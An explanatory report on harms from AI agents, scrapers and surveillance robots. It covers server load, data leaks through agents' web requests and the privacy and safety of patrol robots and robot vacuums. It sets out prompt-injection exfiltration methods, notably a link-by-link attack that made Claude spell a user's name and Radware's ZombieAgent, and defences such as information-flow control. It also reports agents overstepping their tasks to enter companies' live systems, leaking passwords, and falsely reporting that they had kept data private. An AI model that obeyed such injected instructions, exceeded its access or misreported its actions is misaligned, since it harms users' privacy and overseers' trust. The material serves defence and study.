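The cause was hard to find in May too. On Friday engineers limited the heaviest users, identified from a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites. The outage continued through the weekend. On Monday they read the query service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. Such a sample is good for finding visitors who send many requests, but a query that needs a lot of computation counts the same as one that needs little. A scraper that sent 1,000 heavy queries an hour would leave about eight entries in the sample, which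 are easy to miss among Wikipedia's traffic.

OpenAI's role in the outage is uncertain. In October, Wikimedia announced that agents operated by the company had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, potentially contributing to the outage (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The Reuters story in Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), states more strongly that the agents' visits seemed to have triggered it. The engineers attribute the outage to scrapers in their record and do not name a company. The service was also already fragile because it relies on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018. The engineers' record is good evidence that read requests caused the outage, but it does not establish who sent them.

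### How small requests add up

Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a research group's database running on a server with two processor cores. By the end of September 2025, the database was receiving about a million requests a day. Pages timed out, and the group had to restart the server periodically because its memory filled up. Scrapers kept requesting pages from the site's revision history, where the software generates a comparison page for any two versions of an entry.

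The arithmetic below uses Semlab's traffic and processor count, but the other figures are invented for illustration. Suppose 10,000 agents each read 100 pages a day. Each agent requests a page about every 14 minutes, which is slower than a person browsing. Together they send a million requests a day, or 11.6 a second.

Let λ be the number of requests per second, s the seconds of processor time that each page needs, and c the number of cores. The server keeps up only while

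λ × s < c.

If a plain page needs 0.05 seconds, then λ × s = 0.58, and a server with two cores is less than a third busy. If a comparison page needs 0.25 seconds, then at the same request rate λ × s = 2.9, which is more than the two cores can handle. The server can finish eight of these pages a second, so its queue grows by 3.6 requests every second. After one minute, about 214 requests are waiting, and a new visitor will wait 27 seconds. Visitors who reload the page make the queue longer. No agent can tell from its own 100 pages whether the server is keeping up or falling behind.

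Even if a server can handle the traffic, its owner may have to pay for it. If each page is half a megabyte, a million pages a day add up to 500 gigabytes. At a hosting price of $0.09 per gigabyte, the owner pays $45 a day, or $1,350 a month, though each agent adds less than half a cent to the daily bill.

Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of files in a month, costing more than $5,000 in bandwidth.

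### The crawler operators' side

Companies that send out crawlers and agents point out that the pages are public and that search engines have copied the web for decades. The AI search company Perplexity made a narrower argument in 2025, after the network company Cloudflare accused it of evading websites' blocks. Perplexity distinguished a crawler that collects pages in bulk from an assistant that fetches a page because a user has just asked about it. On this view, the assistant should have the same access as its user. The argument is reasonable for one user with one question, but it is weaker when that question leads the assistant to open 100 pages, because the user would probably have opened only a few.

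Some of the damage may be due to ignorance. According to slides by the Wikimedia Foundation, big companies don't always have a clear view of their own traffic, since several teams may collect the same data separately, and newcomers don't understand the costs they cause. The foundation also complains of crawlers that use false identities and ignore robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner wants bots to leave alone. Companies whose bots identify themselves honestly may get the blame for bots that use false identities.

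The museum collections platform museum-digital (2025) describes scrapers as a free stress test because they find slow pages that its developers have not yet improved. But it says that timelines, image processing and PDF creation are hard to speed up. Site owners also have less control over scrapers than over a planned stress test, which they can run at a quiet hour and stop when they want.

OpenAI told Reuters that it appreciated Wikimedia's "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. Wikimedia had objected partly to having to produce those findings. It wants AI companies to run their systems so that a non-profit site can easily identify them and choose how they use its services.

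### Remedies and what they cost

**Rate limits** cap how many requests a visitor may make in a given time. Wikimedia began introducing them across its programming interfaces in March 2026 (Tweed, 2026, *New global API rate limits*). They work well against a single program that makes too many requests. In the example above, however, each of the 10,000 agents makes only 100 requests a day. If each agent has its own network address, a limit strict enough to stop them would also stop many people.

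Limits and emergency blocks also affect users who do no harm. In January 2026 scrapers took the Wikidata query service down completely, and an engineer hastily blocked traffic that did not identify itself properly. Novaknown reports that the block affected someone whose program made two requests an hour. That month the operator of a Wikidata mirror, a separate copy meant to keep heavy queries off Wikimedia's own servers, also ran into a limit. The operator wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that several emails asking for a higher allowance had gone unanswered. Blocking the mirror's updates could increase the load on Wikimedia's servers.

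OpenRefine, a free tool for cleaning up data, depends on a service that matches names in a spreadsheet to Wikidata entries. Part of that service ran on a private server. According to a discussion on the tool's forum, *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, its volunteer maintainers redirected the private server to Wikimedia's own hosting, which is exempt from Wikimedia's rate limits. They had to do this because of traffic from other sources.

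**Caches** store a finished page so that the server doesn't have to build it again. They take few resources to run and visitors don't notice them, but they help only if several people want the same page. A scraper reading every comparison between page versions in a wiki's history requests each one once, and the queries people send to a query service are often unique. A cache may also return an old version of a page, which is harmless for a biography of Mozart but not for a list of available hospital beds.

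**Bulk downloads** replace millions of page requests with a few large files. Wikimedia offers complete copies of its databases for free and sells faster access to companies that need it. This works for a company training a model, but an agent that only needs to look up a date would have to download an entire encyclopedia. A small archive may also have nobody to prepare the files and keep them current.

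**Challenges to visitors** increase the computing that scraping requires. Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects adopted in 2025, has the visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it shows the page. A person waits a second or two, while a scraper that keeps changing its identity has to solve the puzzle repeatedly. The puzzle takes longer on an old phone and fails in a browser that doesn't run scripts. Anubis can also shut out useful bots, such as those that preserve pages for web archives. In August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit site for sharing code, reported that AI crawlers had started solving the puzzles. Semlab mentions a common alternative, which is to route all traffic through an outside company that filters out bots, but that company can then see who visits the site.

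The website's owner pays for all of these measures, but the company running the agents is better placed to prevent the load. It can count requests to each site across all its agents, which no single agent can do, and slow all the agents down when a server starts responding slowly. It could also keep one copy of each page for its agents to share. In the worked example, if the 10,000 agents were reading the same 5,000 pages, sharing copies would reduce a million requests a day to 5,000. The agents would sometimes read a page that was a few hours old, and the company would have to pay for the storage.

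## Requests that carry private data out

A read request uses the receiving server's capacity and also sends information to the server's owner. If the agent making the request has access to private data, the request can include that data.

### What a request reveals

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant to check a confidential agreement for one company to buy another. The assistant searches the web for the target company's debts, so the search provider learns that somebody is interested in them. The assistant then opens a report on the target's website, and the address in the request shows the target which report the visitor wanted. If the page has separate links for customers and potential buyers, the assistant's choice reveals still more, even though nobody has attacked the assistant or made a mistake.

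A web address can also carry data that has nothing to do with the page, such as a password-reset code added to the end. Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that website owners may keep anything an address contains, even when Anthropic itself has agreed not to keep a customer's data.

A chat assistant can leak private data this way even without a web tool. Some chat programs automatically display images when the model's answer includes their web addresses. The user's browser requests each image from its address, and any private data the model has put in the address is sent with the request.

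### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can exploit such routes when an agent has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 AI products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft by June 2025.

The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outward route. The other two parts are harder to remove, because users want an assistant to work with their private data, and an assistant that reads email or the web will encounter text written by strangers.

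Some companies sell filters designed to recognise malicious instructions. Willison distrusts them, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still fails against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded emails has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

A single tool can supply more than one part of the trifecta. GitHub's Model Context Protocol server supplied all three, because it let an agent read public reports that anyone could file, open private code and publish proposed changes. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions for Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in tiny type on a web page that posed as a technical guide. Following those instructions, Google's Gemini model collected passwords and code from the user's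 project and sent them out by having a second agent visit a malicious site in a browser.

### Bell and LaPadula's rule against passing secrets down

Computer scientists worked out a formal rule for the outward step in the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical model of security that the US military later used for classified information. The finished model gives every program and file a level, such as "public" or "secret". Let L(p) be the level of a program and L(f) the level of a file. The two main rules are:

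- The program may read the file only if L(p) ≥ L(f).
- The program may write to the file only if L(f) ≥ L(p).

The first rule stops a public program from reading secret files. The second, known as the star property, stops a secret program from copying secret information into a public file. It applies even if the person running the program is trustworthy, because the program might contain hidden code that serves someone else's purposes. An AI model that follows a stranger's hidden instructions poses much the same problem.

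In Bell and LaPadula's model, a program with access to secrets may read public files, because reading a file reveals nothing to anyone, but it may not write to them. On the web, the owner of a public page sees each request for it, so fetching the page is both a read and a write. An agent with access to secrets therefore breaks the rule against writing whenever it fetches a public page.

Under a strict version of the rule, an assistant would lose access to the web as soon as it opened a private email. The security model allows exceptions for "trusted subjects", which are programs shown not to misuse the freedom to write to less protected places. A language model that might obey a malicious web page is a poor candidate for that exception.

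The star property is broader than the trifecta because a system can violate it without an attacker. The lawyer's assistant does so by searching for the target company, even if none of the pages it reads are malicious.

### The leak through Claude's web_fetch tool

Paul's test of Claude in July 2026 shows how a tool can leak private data despite having sensible rules about addresses. Claude had private data from its memory. Anthropic's software summarises a user's recent conversations every day and adds the summary to each new conversation, and Claude can also search the full history. A conversation can therefore leak private data that the user never mentioned in it.

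Claude's web_fetch tool would open an address only if it met one of three conditions:

1. The user had included the address in a message.
2. The address had appeared in the results of a web search.
3. A page that the tool had already fetched contained a link to it.

Paul first asked Claude to visit an address made up of the test site's name followed by his own name. The tool refused because that complete address had not appeared in any of the three places. Even if an attacker persuades Claude to attach a secret to an address, the tool will reject the resulting address, because this protection does not depend on Claude's judgement.

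The third condition left a gap, because the owner of a website decides which links it contains. Paul's home page had 27 links, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for a hyphen. Each led to another page of 27 links, which the server created on demand. To spell a name, Claude opened the page for the first letter, then the page for the first two letters, and so on. The tool allowed every step because each address had appeared as a link on the previous page. The server recorded ten fetches that spelled "ayush-paul".

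In that trial, Paul had openly asked Claude to spell the name. Getting Claude to spell it for a stranger's website was harder, and Paul's first prompt injections were unreliable. The one that worked gave Claude a plausible reason to navigate by the user's name. According to Willison, the site showed this injection only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for a person to spot.

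Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying that it had already found the problem internally. It then closed the gap by removing the third condition. Before the fix, Anthropic's developer documentation had also described such links as allowed, with a warning that some "residual risk" remained. Paul's demonstration shows that the leak was possible, but not how often it would have worked on other users or whether any criminal used it.

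### How much a choice of link can carry

Information theory gives the maximum that an attacker can learn from such choices. One choice among n links carries up to log₂(n) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A series of k choices carries up to

k × log₂(n) bits.

With 27 links to choose from, each fetch carries about 4.75 bits, so ten fetches carry about 47.5. Singling out one of the world's 8.2 billion people takes about 33 bits, or seven fetches. Seven fetches allow about 10.5 billion different sequences (27⁷), while six allow only about 387 million (27⁶).

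Seven fetches would be enough to identify someone only if the attacker and the model shared a numbered list of everyone alive. Spelling a name is less efficient because some letters are much more likely than others and many people share a name. But an attacker who already knows the victim's employer may need only a few letters.

The same calculation shows how many fetches it would take to send other secrets through pages with 27 links:

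| Secret | Number of possibilities | Fetches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code | 1 million | 5 |
| One person in the world | 8.2 billion | 7 |
| Any 16-digit number | 10 million billion | 12 |
| 128-bit access key | 2¹²⁸ | 27 |

Anthropic's address rules slowed the leak. The developer version of the tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If Claude could have freely chosen 200 of those characters from the same 27 symbols, one request would have carried about 950 bits. Sending that much through Paul's links would take 200 fetches.

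Developers can also limit how many pages the tool fetches, although the documentation describes no default limit. Suppose a developer allows five fetches. The first opens the attacker's home page, and the links chosen for the other four can carry about 19 bits, enough to narrow 8.2 billion people to about 15,400. But the attacker can put more links on each page. With 1,000 links per page, those four choices can carry almost 40 bits, more than enough to identify one person.

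### ChatGPT's research agent

Researchers had already found similar leaks in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which writes reports from many sources that can include the user's Gmail account. In 2025, the security company Radware found that hidden instructions in an email could make the agent send out Gmail data without the user clicking on anything, according to OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*. OpenAI fixed the flaw after Radware reported it, and the OECD entry mentions no confirmed theft.

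In January 2026 Radware published a second attack, ZombieAgent, which also used ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services. Radware said OpenAI had responded to the first attack by preventing the agent from adding text to a web address. The new attack therefore supplied a ready-made address for each character, and the agent spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. Paul used the same principle against Claude six months later.

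OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December 2025 and that data thefts had already happened. The entry is an AI-generated summary that identifies no victims, so it is weak evidence that anyone other than researchers used the attack.

### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also expose private data because they read or repeat more than a task needs. *"I leaked secrets": An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review and instead read all the settings stored on the computer, leaking working passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

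The easiest way for a model to find one line in a file is often to read the whole file. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the model reads, and any passwords in the file may remain in the session record. The model may also repeat them later in an answer or a search query.

In 2026 the government-backed AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and Korea tested how often agents mishandle data when nobody has planted malicious instructions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 tasks based on ordinary work, such as welcoming a new employee, booking a flight or writing a public help page from internal records. The agents' tools returned everything they normally would, including material irrelevant to the task.

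Each institute built its own version of the test and ran three unnamed models ten times on each task, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs by answering yes-or-no questions about what the agent had done, such as whether an email contained an access key. A safety question counted only if the agent had reached the relevant step, because an agent that never sends an email has not shown that it would handle the data safely.

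The institutes excluded 17 runs that exceeded a length limit. Adding together the counts they published for the other 703 gives these totals:

| Model | Met every correctness criterion | Met every safety criterion | Met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 of 236 (55%) | 113 of 231 (49%) | 43 of 236 (18%) |
| B | 137 of 235 (58%) | 179 of 226 (79%) | 95 of 235 (40%) |
| C | 120 of 232 (52%) | 99 of 221 (45%) | 51 of 232 (22%) |

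The safety column has smaller totals because no safety question applied in some runs. The models were about equally good at the tasks, but model B was much better at protecting data. A company that chose a model by its task success would therefore learn little about how well it protects data.

In one task, a customer asked about a late laptop and pressed the agent for details about its supplier. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety criterion every time. Most failures in the study were partial, and the agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria across the main groups of runs. They usually recognised passwords and access keys as sensitive, but had more trouble with information that was suitable for one recipient and not for another.

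Agents sometimes revealed information they had recognised as secret. One agent handling a refund noted that the customer must not see the company's internal risk rating. It then included the rating in a message to the customer and reported that it had kept the rating private. False reports like this are also a reason to treat the coding assistant's confession with caution and to rely on records of what an agent did.

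The scores depended on how each institute built the test. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, model B met every criterion in 58% of runs of Singapore's version and 35% of runs of Korea's. People checked only a tenth of the runs, and the simulated user sometimes invented facts or behaved like an assistant. The results are good evidence that these models mishandle data in ordinary work, but the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

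Many of the leaks happened through emails and posts, which a read-only agent could not send. Baek and colleagues also counted an agent as failing when it retrieved more data than it needed or looked at records outside its task. Those failures matter for read-only agents too, because anything an agent has read may influence its next request.

### When reading is itself the harm

Even if data goes no further than the agent, reading it can harm the people it concerns. On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, disclosed that AI models under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential business records. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that some of them contained personal data. The agents got in with passwords and connection settings that organisations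 had left exposed in places such as public code repositories, and through cloud accounts with excessive permissions.

None of the organisations noticed the access. They learned of it only because the AI companies reviewed their own tests and reported what they found. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) adds that CERT-In did not name the companies or the organisations. Neither article describes any damage to the records or explains what happened to the copies in the AI companies' logs.

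Even if all its files are intact, an organisation in this position must replace the exposed passwords, find out whose records the agent read and perhaps tell those people. EU data protection law counts unauthorised access to personal data as a breach, even if nobody changes the data. The organisation also has to trust the AI company's account of what the agent read and who saw the logs.

The harm is smaller if the AI company deletes its copy before anyone looks at it than if a criminal publishes the records. But the people in the records cannot check which happened. A patient whose medical history has passed through an unknown company's test logs has lost control over who can see it, even if no stranger ever reads it.

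A ban on writing would not have prevented the harm in the Indian cases. The organisations needed to protect their passwords and restrict which records each account could read. The agents had exceeded the limits of their tasks, so these incidents do not show that a properly restricted read-only system will break into companies.

### Rules about where an address came from

Anthropic's rules for web_fetch are a form of address provenance, in which a tool opens an address only if it came from an approved source. The check takes little computation and works even when an attacker has deceived the model. However, the model's decision to open an approved address can still reveal information.

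Removing links from the approved sources closed Paul's route, but it also made the tool less useful. Suppose a user gives Claude the address of a software manual's contents page. Claude can read the list of chapters but can no longer open one by following its link. It has to search the web for the chapter or ask the user to paste the address, and a search may miss a page that is new or requires an unusual link.

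A small leak is still possible under the stricter rules. If several of an attacker's pages appear in the search results, the attacker can see which one Claude opens. A choice among ten pages reveals at most 3.3 bits, and the attacker would first have to get all ten into the results. Search queries also go to the search provider. An ordinary attacker can't read the provider's logs, so the queries are less of a theft risk, but a client may still object if a lawyer's AI assistant sends the name of a secret takeover target to a search company.

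### Allowlists

Anthropic's documentation suggests that developers who worry about leaks use an allowlist, which is a list of the only sites a tool may contact. If the attacker's server isn't on the list, the tool can't send data to it, whether letter by letter or in one long address.

Every site on a list of allowed sites must be safe to send information to, as well as safe to read. A stolen password sent to Vanderbilt University's website could have ended up on its public statistics page, even if the site is a reliable source of campus news. If a site saves text from read requests, as the German wiki did, an attacker could use it to collect stolen data.

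Anthropic's tool automatically includes every subdomain of a permitted domain, so permission for example.com also covers docs.example.com. This is convenient for a company's own site but risky for a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain. The documentation also warns about lookalike names, such as a version of "amazon.com" in which the first letter is Cyrillic.

An allowlist works well for an assistant that answers questions from a company's own manuals, but poorly for a research agent, whose users want it to find sources they don't already know. A developer can instead keep private data and web access in separate sessions. The lawyer could ask one assistant to summarise the agreement and another, which has never seen it, to research the target company. The lawyer would then have to copy facts between them and decide what is safe to reveal in each question.

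### Information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks private data as a program uses it, so the program does not have to keep it apart from everything else. The system gives each value a confidentiality level. When the program combines values x and y, the result takes the higher of their levels:

L(result) = max(L(x), L(y)).

The program may send the result to a recipient only if the recipient's level is at least as high as the result's. This applies Bell and LaPadula's second rule to individual pieces of data. An agent could read a private email and still fetch a public page, as long as nothing from the email affects the request.

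CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides an agent's work as follows:

1. One model sees the user's request, but not the contents of emails or web pages, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it, and blocks any tool call that breaks the rules.

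Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. A malicious sentence in the notes might distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that fetches the attacker's website, because the first model wrote the steps without seeing the notes. If the notes give a false email address for the colleague, the software can refuse to send the summary there.

FIDES, a 2025 design by Microsoft researchers, labels data by both confidentiality and trustworthiness. The planning model can refer to an untrusted document by name without reading it, so the agent can handle the document without exposing its planning to any instructions inside.

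CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of email, banking and similar tasks that Shavit later used, with its security guarantees. An agent without the protection completed 84%, and an earlier version of CaMeL completed 67%. A loss of seven percentage points may be acceptable for an agent that handles bank accounts, but AgentDojo does not measure the work of writing rules for a real company's tools. FIDES's developers also used AgentDojo and found that their agent could complete many kinds of task under its security rules. Shavit's later experiment tested a different kind of checker, so its low attack rate does not confirm the guarantees of either design.

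Paul's attack shows why tracking copied data is not enough. Every link on the test site was public, so a simple tracker would have let Claude open any of them. The secret affected only which link Claude chose. A stricter tracker must also treat that choice as private and block any fetch that depends on it, as CaMeL's strict mode does for choices in its program. In an ordinary chat assistant, the model reads the user's memories and the web page together, so any choice might depend on the memories, and a strict tracker would have to block almost all browsing.

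Willison points out that designs for developers do little to help end users who combine tools from different suppliers. The agent's developer has to build the tracking into the software that runs the tools, and someone has to decide who may see which data.

One of Singapore's test tasks shows how difficult those decisions can be. An agent had to send an outside company a summary of a meeting, but the only notes also mentioned that the agent's employer might sue that company. Information-flow control will block the whole summary if the file is labeled confidential, even the parts both sides already know, but if the file is labeled shareable, the remark about the lawsuit can go out too. To send only the shareable parts, someone has to label the notes line by line or approve the finished email.

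## Robots that only watch

An observe-only patrol robot affects the people around it even if it has no arm and never leaks any data. It can weigh more than two adults, moves among pedestrians, and takes up floor space they might need. It also records them, and its network connection may let an outsider look through its cameras or drive it.

### The energy of a moving robot

Kinetic energy, the energy an object has because it is moving, gives a rough idea of the damage it could do in a collision. For a mass of m kilograms moving at v metres per second, the energy in joules is

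E = ½ × m × v².

The K5 is a wheeled security robot, about 1.6 metres tall, that patrols car parks, hospitals and shopping centres. The City of Hayward's *Security robot comes to downtown Hayward* lists the K5 in the Californian city's parking garage at 398 pounds (about 180 kg). At 1.3 metres per second, just under its top speed of 3 mph, that robot had ½ × 180 × 1.3² ≈ 152 joules of kinetic energy. The maker, Knightscope, lists the current model at 420 pounds (190.5 kg) with the same top speed, at which it has 171 joules. A 17 kg suitcase dropped from one metre lands with about the same energy.

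A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing it down reduces that energy more than cutting its weight by the same proportion. At 1 mph, the current K5 has only 19 joules of kinetic energy.

Only part of this energy goes into the person the robot hits. Suppose a K5 at full speed bumps into an 11 kg toddler who is standing in the open, and the two then move on together. If m is the toddler's mass and M the robot's, the impact absorbs

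½ × (m × M) / (m + M) × v² ≈ 9 joules.

The robot keeps most of the remaining energy as motion. A toddler who falls over hits the floor with roughly 40 joules, so the fall may do more harm than the bump. But a toddler standing against a wall cannot move away, and unless the robot brakes, far more of the 171 joules may go into the child's body. The formula also leaves out the robot's weight, which matters if a wheel rolls over a foot, and the force of its motors, which matters if they keep running.

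### Collisions and obstructions

In July 2016, a K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in California, where it was meant to alert the authorities to unusual noises, sudden changes and known criminals. The boy's mother said the robot hit his head, he fell face down and the robot kept moving (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). It reportedly ran over his right foot. He had some swelling and a scraped leg, but no serious injury.

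Knightscope apologised but said that the robot had veered left to avoid the boy, who then ran backwards into it, and that the robot had stopped. According to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company said the robot's video did not show it knocking a child down. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) reports that the shopping centre suspended its robot patrols during the investigation.

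Knightscope said that the robot's sensors registered no vibration and that its motors did not cut out as they would on meeting an obstacle. This could mean that the robot touched the child only lightly, or that it failed to detect a collision. The company also pointed to 25,000 miles of driving without a reported incident. If the sensors can miss a collision, that record depends on people reporting what happened, and the parents said a guard had told them about another child hurt only days earlier.

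A robot can also injure people without touching them. Delivery robots do more than observe, but they share pavements and crossings with pedestrians, as patrol robots do. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light on 26 October. A bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. The robot's weight hardly mattered, because a driver would probably brake for a much lighter one too.

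The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship, the operator, said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. The city's transport company accused the robot of leaving the scene. Starship replied that its data showed the robot waiting beside the road for several minutes. Starship is routing its robots around the junction while it investigates.

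Several robots can block a path that one would leave open. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a group of Coco delivery robots bunched up on a pavement when an error made them all change route as they left their station. A wheelchair user might have had to go into the road to get past them. Testing the robots one at a time would not have revealed this problem.

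### What safety standards require

Most robot safety standards began in factories. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 10218, an international standard for industrial robots, treats safety as preventing harm from hardware failures and software faults. ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that work next to people, lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can take, so engineers can work out how fast a robot may safely move. But those limits are for workers near industrial robots and are based on pain thresholds from tests on adults, so they are a poor guide to what a toddler in a shopping centre can withstand.

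ISO 13482, published in 2014, fits a patrol robot more closely because it covers personal care robots that move among untrained people. The maker must identify hazards such as collisions, remove them through the design where possible, add protective devices for those that remain, and warn users about the rest. But a security robot is not a personal care robot, so its maker may have to use parts of several standards.

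The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or do both. Shopping centres can't fence off their robots, so detection is the realistic option. The K5 in the Stanford collision had nearly 30 sensors and still hurt a child, whichever account is right.

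The robot never touched the bus passengers in Tallinn, so limits on contact would not have protected them. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not cover the full range of risks from AI-controlled robots. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability rules.

### Bystanders who never agreed

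Knightscope's data sheet for the current K5 lists four wide-angle cameras, a thermal camera, four microphones and automatic number-plate recognition, and the service includes 30 days of raw video storage. Hayward planned to extend its robot's patrols from the garage to the grounds of its new library, where visitors would have no practical way to refuse being recorded.

Police can search such recordings for particular people or cars. MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* draws on records that police in another Californian city released about their K5. The department presented the robot as a visible deterrent that would also provide round-the-clock surveillance. If a pedestrian passes it every day, the police may have a record of their movements without suspecting them of anything.

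In a home, the owner agrees to the recording, but visitors may not know about it. For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans about a social robot, one designed to interact with people. Participants read a description combining features of five products on sale, including cameras, voice recognition and home mapping. They wanted physical privacy controls and a clear sign when the robot was collecting data. If the robot was for a child, they wanted it to ask permission each time it used the child's data. US health privacy law does not cover robots used for medical purposes, but participants expected it to.

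The interviewers did not mention privacy until the last part of the conversation, so participants who brought it up earlier did so unprompted. But the participants were imagining a robot rather than living with one, and all of them answered as possible buyers.

Two earlier studies cited by Bell and colleagues suggest different levels of concern about privacy. In a survey of US adults, most of them parents, respondents saw how a robot in the living room could be useful but worried that guests and children might not realise what it records. In an analysis of online video reviews of home robots, only 7% of comments concerned privacy. Reviews mostly reflect the views of people interested in owning a robot, so the low figure is weak evidence about how guests feel.

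### Images and maps from robot vacuums

Many robot vacuums use cameras to avoid obstacles and map the rooms they clean. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers in Venezuela, hired to label images for training AI, had posted pictures from Roomba vacuums in online groups. One showed a woman on a toilet. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, said that the pictures came from special test robots whose users had agreed to the recording, and that it was ending its contract with the labelling company. The company had asked those users to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way.

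In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to other people's robot vacuums while trying to steer his own DJI Romo with a game controller. DJI's servers should have accepted his login token only for his own machine, but they treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

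Azdoufal demonstrated this to The Verge, a technology news site. Using only a serial number, he found a vacuum that a Verge journalist had reviewed, then obtained an accurate floor plan of the journalist's flat and a live video feed. PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026) notes that DJI had already told The Verge it had fixed the problem.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the flaw in an internal review in late January, before two researchers reported it, and has since fixed it completely. DJI may well have found the flaw first, but the demonstration shows its early assurance was wrong. The company also says it found no evidence of misuse and that most of the activity came from researchers' tests. Owners can't verify this because they can't inspect the server records.

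Other makers have had similar problems. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) describes a flaw in Shark vacuums that let someone with a digital certificate taken from one machine control others in the same cloud region. The flaw exposed live video, stored maps and unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords, which could put other devices in the home at risk. A researcher reported it in March 2026, but it still had not been fixed on 20 July, when *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (Mirchandani, 2026) put the number of affected devices in the millions.

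In October, Azdoufal found that he could also reach what appeared to be every active robot made by Energize Lab. Bell and colleagues had based their description on five products, including the company's Eilik. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations, or about 190 per robot.

These flaws are evidence of what an outsider could have seen, but not of how many people were spied on. Because the products rely on their makers' central servers, one mistake on a server can expose every home with the same product.

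### Data sent to the maker

A robot with no security flaw may still send data to its maker without the owner's knowledge. In September 2025 the robot security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 humanoid robot, made by the Chinese company Unitree, sent status data to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. Unitree said that month that it had fixed most of the security and network problems its users had found.

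Regular status reports can help a robot's maker find faults, and a battery reading reveals much less than a video. But an owner who doesn't know about a connection can't check what passes through it, and a software update could change what the robot sends.

The United States banned sales of Chinese humanoid robots in July over fears of hijacking, data theft and tampered updates, according to the Russian-language article *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (Antipov, 2026). Any maker that can update a robot remotely can change how it behaves, so the risk isn't limited to Chinese companies.

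### Hijacked robots

Someone who takes over a robot can do anything its hardware allows, whatever role the operator assigned it. They can drive an observe-only robot around and watch through its camera. The K5 also has a loudspeaker, a two-way intercom and strobe lights, which a hijacker might use to frighten or mislead people.

In May 2024, hijackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities. According to Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, a family in Minnesota heard a hijacker shout racist abuse through their vacuum, and another vacuum chased its owner's dog. The family might never have known about the intrusion if the hijacker had stayed silent. Ecovacs said the attackers had tried passwords stolen from other services, and it promised a security update.

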